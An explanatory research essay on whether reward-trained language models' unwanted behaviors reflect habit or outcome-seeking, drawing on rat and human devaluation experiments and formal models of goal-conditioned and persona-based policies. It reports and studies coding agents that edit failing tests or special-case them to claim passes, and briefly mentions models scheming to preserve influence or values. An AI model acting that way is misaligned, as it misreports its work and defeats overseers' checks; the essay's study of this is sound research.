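# Why habit and outcome-seeking may not be rival hypotheses for trained language models

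## What habit and outcome-seeking mean, and why they are set against each other

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies train many of these models further by reinforcement learning, a method that makes a system's better-scoring attempts more likely, and the resulting models can carry out long tasks with software tools. Some of them develop persistent behaviors that nobody asked for. Observers usually explain such a behavior either as a habit triggered by familiar cues or as something the model does because it expects the behavior to bring about an outcome it seeks. The two explanations predict different behavior in new situations, and AI safety researchers have argued over them for years, though both may be true of the same behavior.

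### From predicting text to acting

Training begins with pretraining, which produces a base model. The developer runs a very large amount of text through the network and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. To predict what novelists, lawyers and programmers write, the network has to learn a lot about what such people are trying to do. The text also contains descriptions of AI systems, tests and rewards.

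Reward training, meaning reinforcement learning on scored attempts, then turns the text predictor into an agent. Barber and Denain describe how AI companies do this in an article for the research institute Epoch AI. The model receives a task and a set of actions it may take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and makes an attempt. A grader, typically an automated test or another language model with a marking scheme, scores the attempt. The developer uses the scored attempts to update the model's weights. In one of their examples, the task is to fix a bug in a software repository with failing tests, and the grader runs the tests.

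The update itself is simple in outline. Write π(a | s) for the policy, the probability that the model takes action *a* when *s* is what it has in view. In the most basic version of the method, each action in an attempt shifts the weights θ by

Δθ ∝ (R − R̄) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where R is the attempt's score and R̄ is the average score over several attempts at the same task. The last term is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the action more probable. An above-average attempt moves them that way, and a below-average attempt moves them back. If every attempt earns the same score, nothing changes, which is why developers look for tasks that the model solves sometimes but not always. The score enters only as a multiplier. It sets how far the weights move and in which direction, and the model need never see it.

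### An agent that edits its tests

Much of this training concerns code. *PreciseCoder* (2026), a paper on training models to debug, says that leading laboratories commonly use unit test results as the only reward. A unit test is a short program that checks whether code returns the expected answer. Such tests have gaps, and Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) note in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* that incomplete tests let a model in training earn full credit without solving the task.

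Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a function that handles dates. The agent writes a patch and runs the tests, and two fail. It revises the patch, but one test still fails. It then opens the test file, replaces the expected value with whatever its own function returns, reruns the tests and reports that they all pass. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task.

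Real coding agents sometimes cheat to pass tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two standard collections of coding problems so that the tests contradicted the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. With one expected value changed per task, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks built from SWE-bench, which uses real repositories with many files, and 2.9% of those built from LiveCodeBench, which uses short self-contained problems. Anthropic's Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, against explicit instructions. GPT-5 used several methods, including code that recognizes a particular test and returns the answer it expects. On one set of tasks, stricter instructions to stop and report flawed tests cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%.

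Those models date from 2025, and current models vary widely in how often they cheat. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its safety tests, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in an average of 8.0% of runs across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the lowest and highest rates in the same ranking, 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

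We can't tell from these rates why an agent cheats. GPT-5's drop from 76% to 2.9% could mean that its cheating is a habit that depends on the cues of a large repository. It could also mean that GPT-5 was trying to pass the tests and cheated more on the repository tasks because Zhong and colleagues gave the agents more tools there. The effect of wording is just as ambiguous, since an instruction can act as a cue or change what the model counts as success.

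### Two definitions and two tests

Psychologists who study animals and people use a stricter vocabulary. A habit is an action that a cue triggers because the action was reinforced in the presence of that cue in the past, regardless of what its result is worth now. Outcome-seeking is choosing an action because one expects it to produce a result that one wants now. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) call the second kind of behavior "goal-directed" and require that it reflect knowledge of what the action leads to and that the subject desire that result at the moment of choice.

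Each condition has its own test. In a revaluation test, the experimenter changes the outcome's value without retraining the action, then checks whether the action changes. For example, after a rat has learned to press a lever for food, the experimenter makes the food unpalatable to the rat and then gives it access to the lever again. In a contingency test, the experimenter changes whether the action still produces the outcome, for example by making the food equally available whether or not the rat presses. An outcome-seeking rat presses less in both tests.

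As a precaution, experimenters deliver no food during the revaluation test. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) reports that even heavily trained actions adjust quickly once the spoiled food follows each press. A rat that stops pressing under those conditions may have learned from the bad result, so its behavior no longer shows what guided the first press.

Both tests can be applied to the coding agent, with frozen weights serving the same purpose as withholding the food. To test revaluation, the experimenter credibly tells the agent that test results don't count in this session and that an engineer will judge the patch by reading it. To test contingency, the experimenter tells the agent that the grader restores the original test file before running it, so editing that file can no longer produce a pass. An agent that edits the file out of habit keeps doing so in both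 conditions, while one that edits it to get credit for passing stops.

Failing the test is weaker evidence of habit than passing it is of outcome-seeking. Balleine and Dezfouli warn that researchers often call an action a habit merely because it did not respond to the change in value, when the subject may have been confused or forgetful. The change may also have been too slight, which Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, found can make goal-directed actions look like habits. With a language model, the experimenter may also revalue the wrong outcome. If the agent pursues passing tests for their own sake, telling it that nobody will count them does not change the value of that outcome, so the agent keeps editing and wrongly appears habitual.

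### The dispute over what reward training produces

The argument about language models began with a broader one about reinforcement learning. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputed many writers' assumption that a capable system trained on reward would come to pursue reward. He argued instead that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. While the robot does so, the computations running in its network concern where the trash is and how to grip it. The update strengthens those computations, producing something like a rule that triggers a grasping routine when trash appears in the middle of the visual field. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button, because they played no part in the success.

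Turner argues that training selects for everything that goes along with reward just as strongly as for reward itself, in answer to the objection that selecting for high reward should yield agents that aim at it. If an agent scores only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in view, then reaching red objects earns exactly as much as seeking reward does. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive fitness, but people ended up caring about many other things. Turner accordingly defines a "reward optimizer" strictly, as an agent that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one.

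Turner and Quintin Pope built a wider theory on the same idea. As CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes it, human values are influences on decisions, called shards, that are formed by reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. Introducing an interview with Pope, the podcast AXRP (2023) asked whether advanced AI would look like ruthless, coherent optimization or like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". The desires need not be reflexes. Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) describes small shards that run a fixed sequence when triggered, and large ones that plan and bargain with each other.

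Others expect something more general. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from the principle that a pattern inside a model gains influence when the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it. If some of the tests used in training on coding tasks are wrong, a motive to score well earns a higher score than a motive to write correct code, because it also leads the model to pass the wrong tests. They name two other arrangements that could score equally well. One is scheming, in which the model pursues a long-term goal and does well in training to keep its influence. The other is a "kludge" of several narrower motives that together produce high-scoring behavior.

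Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to doubt that the kludge will be very fragmented. Each time a model enters a new training environment where none of its narrow rules applies, but where it knows what would score well, the update strengthens the broader motive. This argument is stronger the more varied training is. They concede that developers may use only a few kinds of grader, in which case one motive for each would be enough, and that narrow rules are faster.

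Since the 2022 essay, Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, has come to consider reward optimization more likely, but still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously from reinforcement learning. The essay did not analyze the effect of pretraining. Unlike the robot, a language model has the concept of reward before reward training starts, so reasoning about reward can appear in early attempts and be reinforced by the same updates. On Turner's view, most reward hacking is not evidence of reward optimization. A model that hard-codes the answers to tests has found an unintended way to meet the specification, but may not be seeking the score itself.

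The positions make different predictions when the setting changes. Suppose a company moves the coding agent to its finance department, where it reconciles accounts in a spreadsheet and a script flags totals that do not match. Someone who follows Turner's 2022 argument would expect the agent to edit tests only when the cues are present, namely a failing test run and a test file it can change. The spreadsheet has neither, so they would expect other patterns to take over. Some carry-over is possible. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (Lang, 2023) points out that a network applies what it has learned to situations that resemble the original ones, and an error flag may resemble a failing test. Someone who expects reward-seeking would predict that the agent works out what determines its score here and acts on that, by changing the script or by entering a false figure that makes the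 totals agree. A scheming agent might do the accounts honestly for as long as being caught would reduce its influence, so honest bookkeeping is compatible with more than one of these views.

Which forecast is right matters both for predicting cheating on other tasks and for preventing it. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a warning that such cheating is a sign of trouble where more is at stake. That inference is sound if a single general motive causes the cheating, but much weaker if the cheating depends on cues found only in coding tasks. Removing the cue may be enough to stop a habit, whereas an agent determined to pass will look for another way. Zhong and colleagues found that making the test files read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, but left other ways to cheat open.

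### Three questions inside one dispute

Each side of the dispute usually combines answers to three separate questions: how the model acquired the behavior, what it computes when it acts, and how widely the behavior applies. On the habit view, reinforcement produced the behavior, a cue triggers it without any consideration of consequences, and it occurs only in the contexts where the model was trained. On the outcome-seeking view, the model works out what its actions will lead to and pursues the same goal everywhere.

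The two sides give nearly the same account of acquisition. Turner's trash-grasping rule and Mallen and Shlegeris's reward-seeker develop through the same updates, so knowing that reward training produced the test-editing doesn't answer the other two questions. The remaining question about acquisition is how much reward training built and how much the base model already contained.

Lang describes a spectrum of ways an agent might compute its actions. At one end, the agent has learned a chain of actions backwards from reward, one step at a time, and does whatever is locally sensible without representing the final result. At the other end, it predicts where different plans would lead and picks the best. The revaluation and contingency tests provide evidence about where an agent falls on this spectrum, but a result in one setting does not show how far the behavior extends.

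The range of contexts in which a model pursues a goal can vary independently of how distant the goal is. Mallen and Shlegeris cite a model from Anthropic researchers that pursued reward hacks in coding but behaved as its developers intended in chat. They also mention Claude 3 Opus, which in some experiments schemed to protect animal welfare in contexts that concerned animals and to protect its harmlessness in others. They grant that it may have cared about both throughout, but the case illustrates how a model could plan toward a distant goal in only one kind of context.

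The coding agent could easily combine the answers in a way that neither package allows. Its behavior could be produced by reinforcement, guided by foresight, and limited to one kind of work. Suppose thousands of scored programming tasks taught the agent to edit tests. When a test fails, it considers whether an edit will survive until grading. If it learns that the grader restores the test file, it leaves the file alone and writes code that recognizes the test instead. If it learns that an engineer will judge the patch by reading it, it does neither and reports the failure. It therefore passes the contingency test and the revaluation test. Yet in the finance department it never looks for the script that checks its totals, because nothing there prompts it to reason this way.

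The reverse is also possible. Another agent might alter any check it fails, whether in code, spreadsheets or written reports, and keep doing so after learning that the check no longer counts. An observer might infer a general goal from the breadth of this behavior alone, or habit from the revaluation test alone. Mixed accounts, which hold that habit and outcome-seeking both contribute to trained behavior, start from combinations like these.

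## Experiments on animals and people: how the two forms of control combine

Psychologists were asking whether behavior comes from habit or purpose long before language models existed. When a hungry rat presses a lever that delivers food, it may be acting to get the food, or reinforcement alone may have trained it to press. Experiments designed to distinguish these explanations found both kinds of control, often within a single stretch of behavior.

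### Spoiling a rat's food

The standard test comes from *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981). Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them a second type regardless of what they did. They then taught each rat to dislike one of the foods by making it ill after it ate that food. For the experimental group this was the earned food, and for the control group it was the free food. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it produced nothing. Rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than rats that disliked the free food. This happened both in an experiment where the two foods had come on separate days and in one where they had alternated within each session.

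Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The lever gave no food during the test so that the rats could not learn from a spoiled pellet. The aversion could therefore reduce pressing only if a rat knew that this lever had produced that food.

In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) recount that moderately trained rats work less for devalued food, while extensively trained rats keep pressing the lever. This finding led to the standard picture of two systems, in which practice gradually moves control from the goal-directed system to the habit system.

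Even a moderately trained rat may need to taste a food again after an illness to learn that it now dislikes it. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier work in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution and were then made ill once by an injection of lithium chloride. In a later test, only rats that had tasted the sugar again since the illness pressed less. The illness had also changed how the sugar would taste to the other rats, but their pressing would have looked like a habit because they had not yet discovered the change.

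### Single responses and whole sequences

Another laboratory found that rats responded less even without the second taste. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the discrepancy depended on how close the response was to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to make two responses in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Half the rats received lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and the other half received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats treated immediately made the second response less often than the others, but both groups made the first response equally often.

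In a second experiment, all the rats became ill right after training, and half of them tasted the sugar again before the test. Tasting it reduced the first response but had no effect on the second. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the sugar's value affects the two responses through different processes. The second response, which is closer to the reward, is affected through a process similar to a conditioned reflex, which needs no further experience with the sugar. The first response depends on what the rat has learned by tasting the sugar again after the illness. A revaluation test can therefore give opposite results for adjacent steps of the same behavior.

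Whether behavior looks like habit or outcome-seeking can also depend on the unit measured. Ostlund, Winterbauer and Balleine (2009), in *Evidence of action sequence chunking in goal-directed instrumental conditioning*, trained rats on two levers so that pressing left then right earned one food and pressing right then left earned another. After the researchers devalued one food, the rats performed fewer of the sequences that had earned it, but presses on the individual levers did not track the devaluation. Counting only presses would therefore have suggested a habit, even though the sequence counts from the same session indicated outcome-seeking.

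Results from longer sequences are harder to interpret. In a rat experiment with five nose pokes per reward, *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* reports that a group with a flexible sequence responded to devaluation on every poke. A group with an invariant sequence responded on the first and third pokes (p = 0.02 and 0.04) but not reliably on the second, fourth and fifth (p above 0.08). This is weak evidence that some pokes were deliberate and others habitual, because the p values are close to either side of the usual threshold. The rats also gave up so quickly without rewards that they completed very few sequences, so the experimenters had to count total pokes instead.

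### A choice in two stages

If animals and people can treat a sequence of actions as one unit, a goal-directed system might choose the unit for its result and then let it run. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, illustrate this hierarchical account with a person who decides to eat at a restaurant across the road. The decision triggers a road-crossing habit of walking to the crossing, looking left and stepping out, and deliberate control resumes on the other side. In what they call the flat account, the rival view, habits are single steps, and an arbitration mechanism decides at each step whether habit or planning controls it.

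To compare the accounts, the experiment gave 15 people 270 trials of a gambling task. On each trial a person pressed one of two keys, A1 or A2, and one of two slot machines appeared. Each key led to its usual machine 70% of the time and to the other machine 30% of the time. The person then pressed A1 or A2 again to play the machine, which had either a 70% or a 20% chance of paying out. On every trial each payout probability had a one-in-seven chance of being redrawn, so people had to keep learning.

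The rare transitions separate habit from planning. Suppose a person presses A1, reaches the machine that A1 rarely leads to, and wins. To reach that machine again, a planner should switch to A2, which usually leads there. Habit would lead them to repeat A1, because A1 came before the win. The participants' choices showed both influences. Winning made them more likely to repeat the first key after either kind of transition (a coefficient of 0.61 in a logistic regression), but the effect was larger after common transitions (an interaction of 0.41).

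Earlier researchers had explained this mixture with the flat account. Dezfouli and Balleine showed that the hierarchical account also produces it. If A1 followed by A2 wins, the person credits the pair as well as each action in it, and may choose the pair again regardless of which machine paid.

The accounts differ in their predictions about the second key press on trials where the machine is not the same as on the trial before. A person who is carrying out A1–A2 as a single sequence should press A2 again, even though it now plays another machine. The flat account gives no reason for the second press to depend on the first in this way. People did tend to repeat the second key when they had won and had also repeated the first key (interaction 1.02, p < 0.008). Winning alone had no significant effect, which is evidence against people simply coming to like A2 on any machine. Simulations of the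 flat account did not reproduce the pattern, and a statistical comparison favored the family of hierarchical models.

Fifteen people is a small sample, and Dezfouli and Balleine grant that their findings don't exclude every account based on stored values. Later experiments with modified versions of the task found planned selection of sequences alongside unplanned repetition of single actions, so sequences probably explain only some habits. Where they do, whether the behavior is habitual depends on which part you consider, because the person chose the pair of key presses for its result but pressed the second key regardless of which machine was on the screen.

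### Habits that set goals, and plans that end in habits

The order can also be reversed, with people choosing a goal by habit and then planning how to reach it. In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, Cushman and Morris (2015) built a mathematical model of this arrangement and found that people adopt it spontaneously in a multi-step task.

Suppose two buttons usually lead to a blue screen. A person presses the first button hoping for blue, but gets a rare red screen and wins money there. An ordinary habit would make the person more likely to press the first button again. A planner would learn that the red screen brings money. But if reinforcement acts on the choice of goal, the person becomes more likely to aim for blue again, and will press the second button if only that one is available, despite never having won anything by pressing it. This action is new and suits its goal,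 but the person aims for blue because of past reinforcement, regardless of what blue is worth.

Planning can also stop partway and rely on stored values for the rest. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) call this "planning until habit" in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*. A chess player does something similar by calculating a few moves ahead and judging the resulting position by feel. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes Keramati and colleagues' experiment, which extended the gambling task to three steps. People's choices reflected planning for the second step and habit for the third, but under time pressure they fell back on habit for both.

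The balance between habit and planning also depends on how much effort planning takes and how much it increases rewards. Kool and colleagues report that signs of planning almost vanished when people had to hold two numbers in memory during the two-stage task. In another experiment, rewards on high-stakes trials were worth five times as much as on other trials. People planned more on the high-stakes trials, but only in a version of the task where planning raised their winnings. In the original version, where simulated planners earned no more than simulated habitual agents, the stakes made no difference. A measurement of how habitual someone is can therefore depend heavily on whether the experiment rewards planning.

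### Stored predictions

Between a stored value and a plan worked out on the spot lies a third possibility, called the successor representation. It is a stored table of which states tend to follow which. Let M(a, s) be the number of times the animal expects to visit state s after taking action a, with later visits usually counting for less, and let R(s) be the reward in that state. The value of the action is then

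V(a) = Σₛ M(a, s) · R(s)

The animal learns M slowly from experience, keeps R separately, and multiplies the two when it has to choose.

Suppose a rat can turn left into a passage to room A, which holds 10 pellets, or right into a passage to room B, which holds 1. After some practice, the table's row for turning left has a 1 under room A and a 0 under room B, and the row for turning right has the reverse. Turning left is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 10, and turning right is worth 0 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 1, so the rat goes left.

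Now the experimenter swaps the food and places the rat directly in each room, so that it finds 1 pellet in A and 10 in B. This changes R but not the table. Turning left is now worth 1 × 1 + 0 × 10 = 1 and turning right is worth 10, so the rat turns right on its next run, without having practiced that turn.

Suppose instead that the food stays where it was and the experimenter swaps the passages. The rat learns of this when the experimenter sets it down partway along each passage and lets it walk to the end. It updates the table's rows for the passages, since those are the places it walked from. It has not made either turn since the change, so the rows for turning left and turning right are out of date. Turning left still comes out at 10. The rat goes left and finds 1 pellet, although it has seen everything it needed to work out the right answer. Going right is correct after both changes,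 but each way of choosing gives a different pattern:

| What the rat relies on | Turn after the food swap | Turn after the passage swap |
|---|---|---|
| A stored value for each turn | left | left |
| A successor table | right | left |
| A map that it searches when choosing | right | right |

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested people for this pattern in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*. Participants first learned sequences of states that led to different rewards. They then relearned only the later part, in which either the rewards or the paths to them had changed. Finally, they judged the starting states, which they had not revisited. People revised their preferences more successfully when the rewards had changed than when the paths had. They still adjusted somewhat to changed paths, so a successor table alone doesn't fit the results either, and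 one combined with planning fits better.

A response can therefore pass the revaluation test even if no one works out its consequences at the time. People can also work them out beforehand. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment by Gershman, Markman and Otto in which participants learned to prefer action A to action B in a first state. They then learned, in separate trials, that the state A led to was worse than the alternative. When they returned to the first state, many switched to B, even though they had never experienced the whole path with its new rewards. Distracting them with a memory task during the final choice did not affect the switch, but distracting them earlier, while they were learning about the later states, weakened it. After this earlier distraction, a short rest before the final choice helped restore the switch. The best explanation is that people had replayed the task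 in their heads and revised the habit in advance.

### Why people so rarely show habits

Long training makes habits in rats, but experimenters have had great trouble repeating this in people. De Wit and colleagues report five failed attempts between 2011 and 2016. In one, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group had two practice trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then visibly disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and checked whether the students still pressed the pedal that had protected it. The group with more practice was no more likely to do so. Two of the other attempts were replications of the only study that had found the effect in people, in which 31 participants pressed keys for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it.

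One explanation is that people have these habits but override them. Hardwick and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, had participants practice for four days which key to press for each symbol, then changed some of the pairings. Participants learned the new pairings easily, but they often pressed the old key in trials that forced them to respond at a fixed moment, only about 300 to 600 milliseconds after the symbol appeared. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues note that the same people responded correctly when given more time. The symbol had prepared the old response, and deliberation usually replaced it before the person acted on it. A test without a time limit would not have detected the habit.

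Two other groups repeated the snack experiments and drew the opposite conclusion, that the task creates habits almost immediately, because most participants failed to cut back on the devalued snack even after just one day of training. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues thought it more likely that the snack had kept some of its value. Participants knew that nobody would make them eat what they earned during the test. They might have wanted it for later, or believed that collecting more would count as doing well.

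They therefore replaced the snacks with money, and made the devalued outcome cost the participant money. Of the 107 students whose data they analyzed, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The amount of training again made no difference, and most students now responded to the devaluation. Those who persisted tended to be the ones on whom the devaluation had worked less well, and persisting was more common among students who had misunderstood the instructions. An exploratory reanalysis of data from the two earlier groups showed the same dependence on how well devaluation had worked. The team had also predicted a single cluster of goal-directed participants, but found two. Even so, the link between persisting and weak devaluation undermines any diagnosis of habit that relies on average ratings to show that the outcome had lost its value, because the average can fall while some individuals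 want the outcome as much as before.

In *Stimulus control of habits*, Turner and Balleine (2023) looked for positive evidence of habit, rather than inferring it only from a failed revaluation test. (This Turner is a psychologist, not the AI researcher who wrote about reward.) They trained 20 rats with two signals and two levers. One signal meant that the left lever would deliver sugar pellets, and the other that the right lever would deliver the same pellets. Illness then turned half the rats against the pellets, but in a test without food these rats pressed as much as the others. All the rats also strongly preferred the lever that matched the current signal. Confused or forgetful rats would not have done this, so the signals appear to have driven the presses. The averse rats did press less when the pellets returned, which confirms that the devaluation had worked.

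A second experiment made one signal unreliable, so that pressing its lever produced pellets on only half of the signal's appearances in the last three training sessions. Rats averse to the pellets pressed less under that signal, but the devaluation did not reduce their pressing under the reliable one. The same animal can therefore act out of habit in response to one cue and for the outcome in response to another within a single session.

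### Habits without values

In all of this, reward has a hand in making habits. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, propose that it doesn't need one. In the usual mathematical model of habit, the animal stores an estimate Q of how much reward an action brings and adjusts it after each reward r. In theirs, it stores only a habit strength H, which grows when the animal takes the action and shrinks when it takes another:

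usual model: Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

value-free model: H ← H + α(c − H)

Here α is a learning rate, and c is 1 if the animal took the action and 0 if it didn't. Reward affects habits only indirectly, because the goal-directed system keeps choosing rewarded actions and the habit system strengthens whatever the animal repeats. Long training then produces insensitivity to devaluation because it involves a lot of repetition. People in Dezfouli and Balleine's gambling task did tend strongly to repeat their first key, whether or not they had won and whichever machine had appeared. Pretraining resembles the value-free rule in that its updates aren't scaled by a score.

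Balleine and Dezfouli also reject the usual model, but they give value a larger role than Miller and colleagues do. Their evidence comes from rats trained to alternate between two actions, with action 1 earning outcome 1 and action 2 earning outcome 2. The experimenters withheld both outcomes until the rats stopped responding, then delivered outcome 1 without requiring a response. The rats performed action 2, which normally came next, rather than action 1. Devaluing outcome 1 did not weaken this effect, so outcome 1 was serving only as a cue. But in a related experiment, rats performed the selected action less vigorously when the outcome it earned had been devalued.

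On their account, a cue selects a candidate action regardless of its value, and an evaluation of that action's outcome then determines whether it is carried out. Dezfouli and Balleine's second-stage result also favors a role for reward. People carried a pair of key presses over to a new machine when the pair had won, but if the habit depended only on repetition, they should have done so after losses too. Neither finding refutes Miller and colleagues outright, because their model also includes a goal-directed system that could account for the sensitivity to outcomes that its habits lack. The disagreement is mostly about whether the two systems compete for control of an action or contribute to it in turn.

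### Testing a model with frozen weights

Even with frozen weights, a language model can learn during a test from the text in front of it. A coding agent that edits a test file and then reads an error message is like a rat that tastes the spoiled pellet during the test. The clearest evidence is therefore the first relevant action after the change, before its result appears. An experimenter can use the same kind of control as Adams and Dickinson, giving one run a message that devalues the outcome of interest and another run an equally long message that devalues something unrelated. Both runs can also start from exactly the same state, which is impossible with a rat.

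Devaluation also has the same problems when used on language models. An agent may keep editing tests because it didn't believe the message, and averaging over many runs would hide this, just as averaging snack ratings did. The experimenter has to decide whether to count decisions to start a routine or the commands within it, because an agent might choose a routine for its result and then issue the commands automatically. The message could then change whether the agent starts the routine without changing the later commands.

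Other parts of this work have no close equivalent in language models. A rat may have to taste its food again before the food's new value affects how much it presses the lever, while a model learns of the change through words, much as de Wit's students learned that an electrode was disconnected. A model with frozen weights can't revise its habits during a rest, so the explanation that fits Gershman's participants doesn't apply to it. If its behavior changes after a message about the new value, the change comes from processing the text in view, though a stored response that takes the outcome's value as an input could still produce that change. Limiting how much a model may write before it acts resembles time pressure, but it also removes text the model could have used.

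The belief in two separate systems also rests on studies of brain damage in rats, which can't be applied directly to language models. Balleine and Dezfouli describe rats that lost their sensitivity to outcomes after damage to one set of brain regions, and heavily trained rats that stayed sensitive after damage to another. A language model has no known counterpart to those regions, and a single network could use many of the same parts to compute both cue-driven and outcome-driven responses.

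## Three mixed accounts and what each predicts

A single network could combine habit and outcome-seeking in at least three ways. It could store responses that take the current goal as an input, act as a character with a certain goal would act, or choose whole routines for their results and then run them when cues appear. Each account can be written as a formula, and the three predict different behavior when an experimenter changes the outcome, the cue or the character that the context implies.

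Two simpler policies mark the extremes. A fixed habit responds only to a cue c, so its policy is π(a | c). For the coding agent, the cue is a failing test together with an editable test file. A general planner instead chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σₒ P(o | s, a) · U(o)

where o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | s, a) is the estimated probability of each outcome after action a in situation s, and U(o) is how much the planner wants that outcome now. Editing the test file wins this comparison only while an edit is likely to produce a pass and a pass is worth having.

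### Habits that take the goal as an input

An outcome-sensitive habit is a stored policy with one extra input:

π(a | s, g)

Here g is the goal, or the current value of the outcome. The network maps the situation and g directly to an action, without predicting the action's outcome.

Reinforcement learning researchers build such policies on purpose. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes a common setup in which each training episode starts with a randomly drawn situation and goal. The goal stays fixed throughout the episode, the agent sees it at every step, and it determines the reward. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of this research, reports that such networks transfer learning between goals and handle new goals well. It also notes that a set of separate policies, with a switch that selects the right one for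 each goal, fits the same formula. An outcome-sensitive habit can therefore be anything from a short list of stored responses to a flexible skill.

A language model has no separate input for the goal g, so it has to infer g from the text. Suppose the coding agent was trained on two kinds of session. In some, test results determined the score, and editing a failing test raised it. In others, an engineer read the patch, and editing a test lowered the score. After training, the agent edits tests in 80% of the sessions scored by test results and in 5% of those where an engineer reads the patch.

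An experimenter freezes the weights and, partway through a session where tests count, tells the agent that an engineer will judge the patch instead. The goal input g changes and the editing rate falls to 5%, so the agent passes the revaluation test without predicting what an edit would do. If the experimenter instead says that the grader restores the original test file, g stays the same and the agent still edits 80% of the time. The successor representation produces the same pattern.

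This example requires both kinds of session. If test results had determined the score in every session, using g would not have improved the network's score, and training would have produced a fixed habit. The account therefore predicts that a network will be sensitive only to the features of the goal that varied in training.

### Goals that belong to a character

Context-inferred goal pursuit starts in pretraining, where a model learns to predict what people with various aims will do next. The model can then act as a weighted mixture of characters:

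π(a | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · π(a | x, z)

Here x is the context, P(z | x) is the weight the context gives to character z, and π(a | x, z) is what that character would do. The goal belongs to the character, and the model pursues it for as long as the context makes that character likely.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this idea. In its example, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the completion, David, who secretly wants the same job, gives her a lukewarm reference. Writing this requires some model of what each character wants and knows.

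In Marks and colleagues' theory, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over characters, or personas. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant who answers users. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so versions of the Assistant that would have given the trained response become more probable, and the others less. The result is still a distribution, and a conversation can shift it again. Marks and colleagues argue that this is why a prompt full of examples in which the Assistant agrees to harmful requests can make a model agree to the next one, since the examples are overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies.

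Reward training fits the same picture if it includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyze this kind of training. The penalty is a multiple β of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They show that the best trade-off between score and penalty is

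π_new(τ) = π_base(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where τ is a complete attempt, r(τ) is its score and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Putting the mixture of characters into the formula gives the new weight of each character:

P_new(z) ∝ P_base(z) · E_z[exp(r/β)]

E_z is the average over the attempts that character z would make.

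For the coding agent, suppose the base model gives 90% of the weight to a conscientious engineer, who passes the tests in 30% of attempts, and 10% to a corner-cutter, who edits tests when necessary and passes in 90%. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and β is set so that a pass multiplies an attempt's weight by 11 and a failure leaves it unchanged. The engineer's weight is then multiplied by 0.3 × 11 + 0.7 × 1 = 4, and the corner-cutter's by 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10. Their new weights are in the ratio 3.6 to 1, so the corner-cutter's share rises from 10% to about 22%.

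In the same calculation, reward training shifts weights and also makes the engineer's passing attempts more likely relative to the failing ones, which raises that character's pass rate from 30% to 82.5%. Some of the responses that become more common may be routines that involve no thought of consequences, so a character can acquire habits.

The formula is an idealization. Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, and the base model's proportions disappear. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that in practice an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. Long training with little restraint could leave much less of the original mixture than the Bayesian picture implies.

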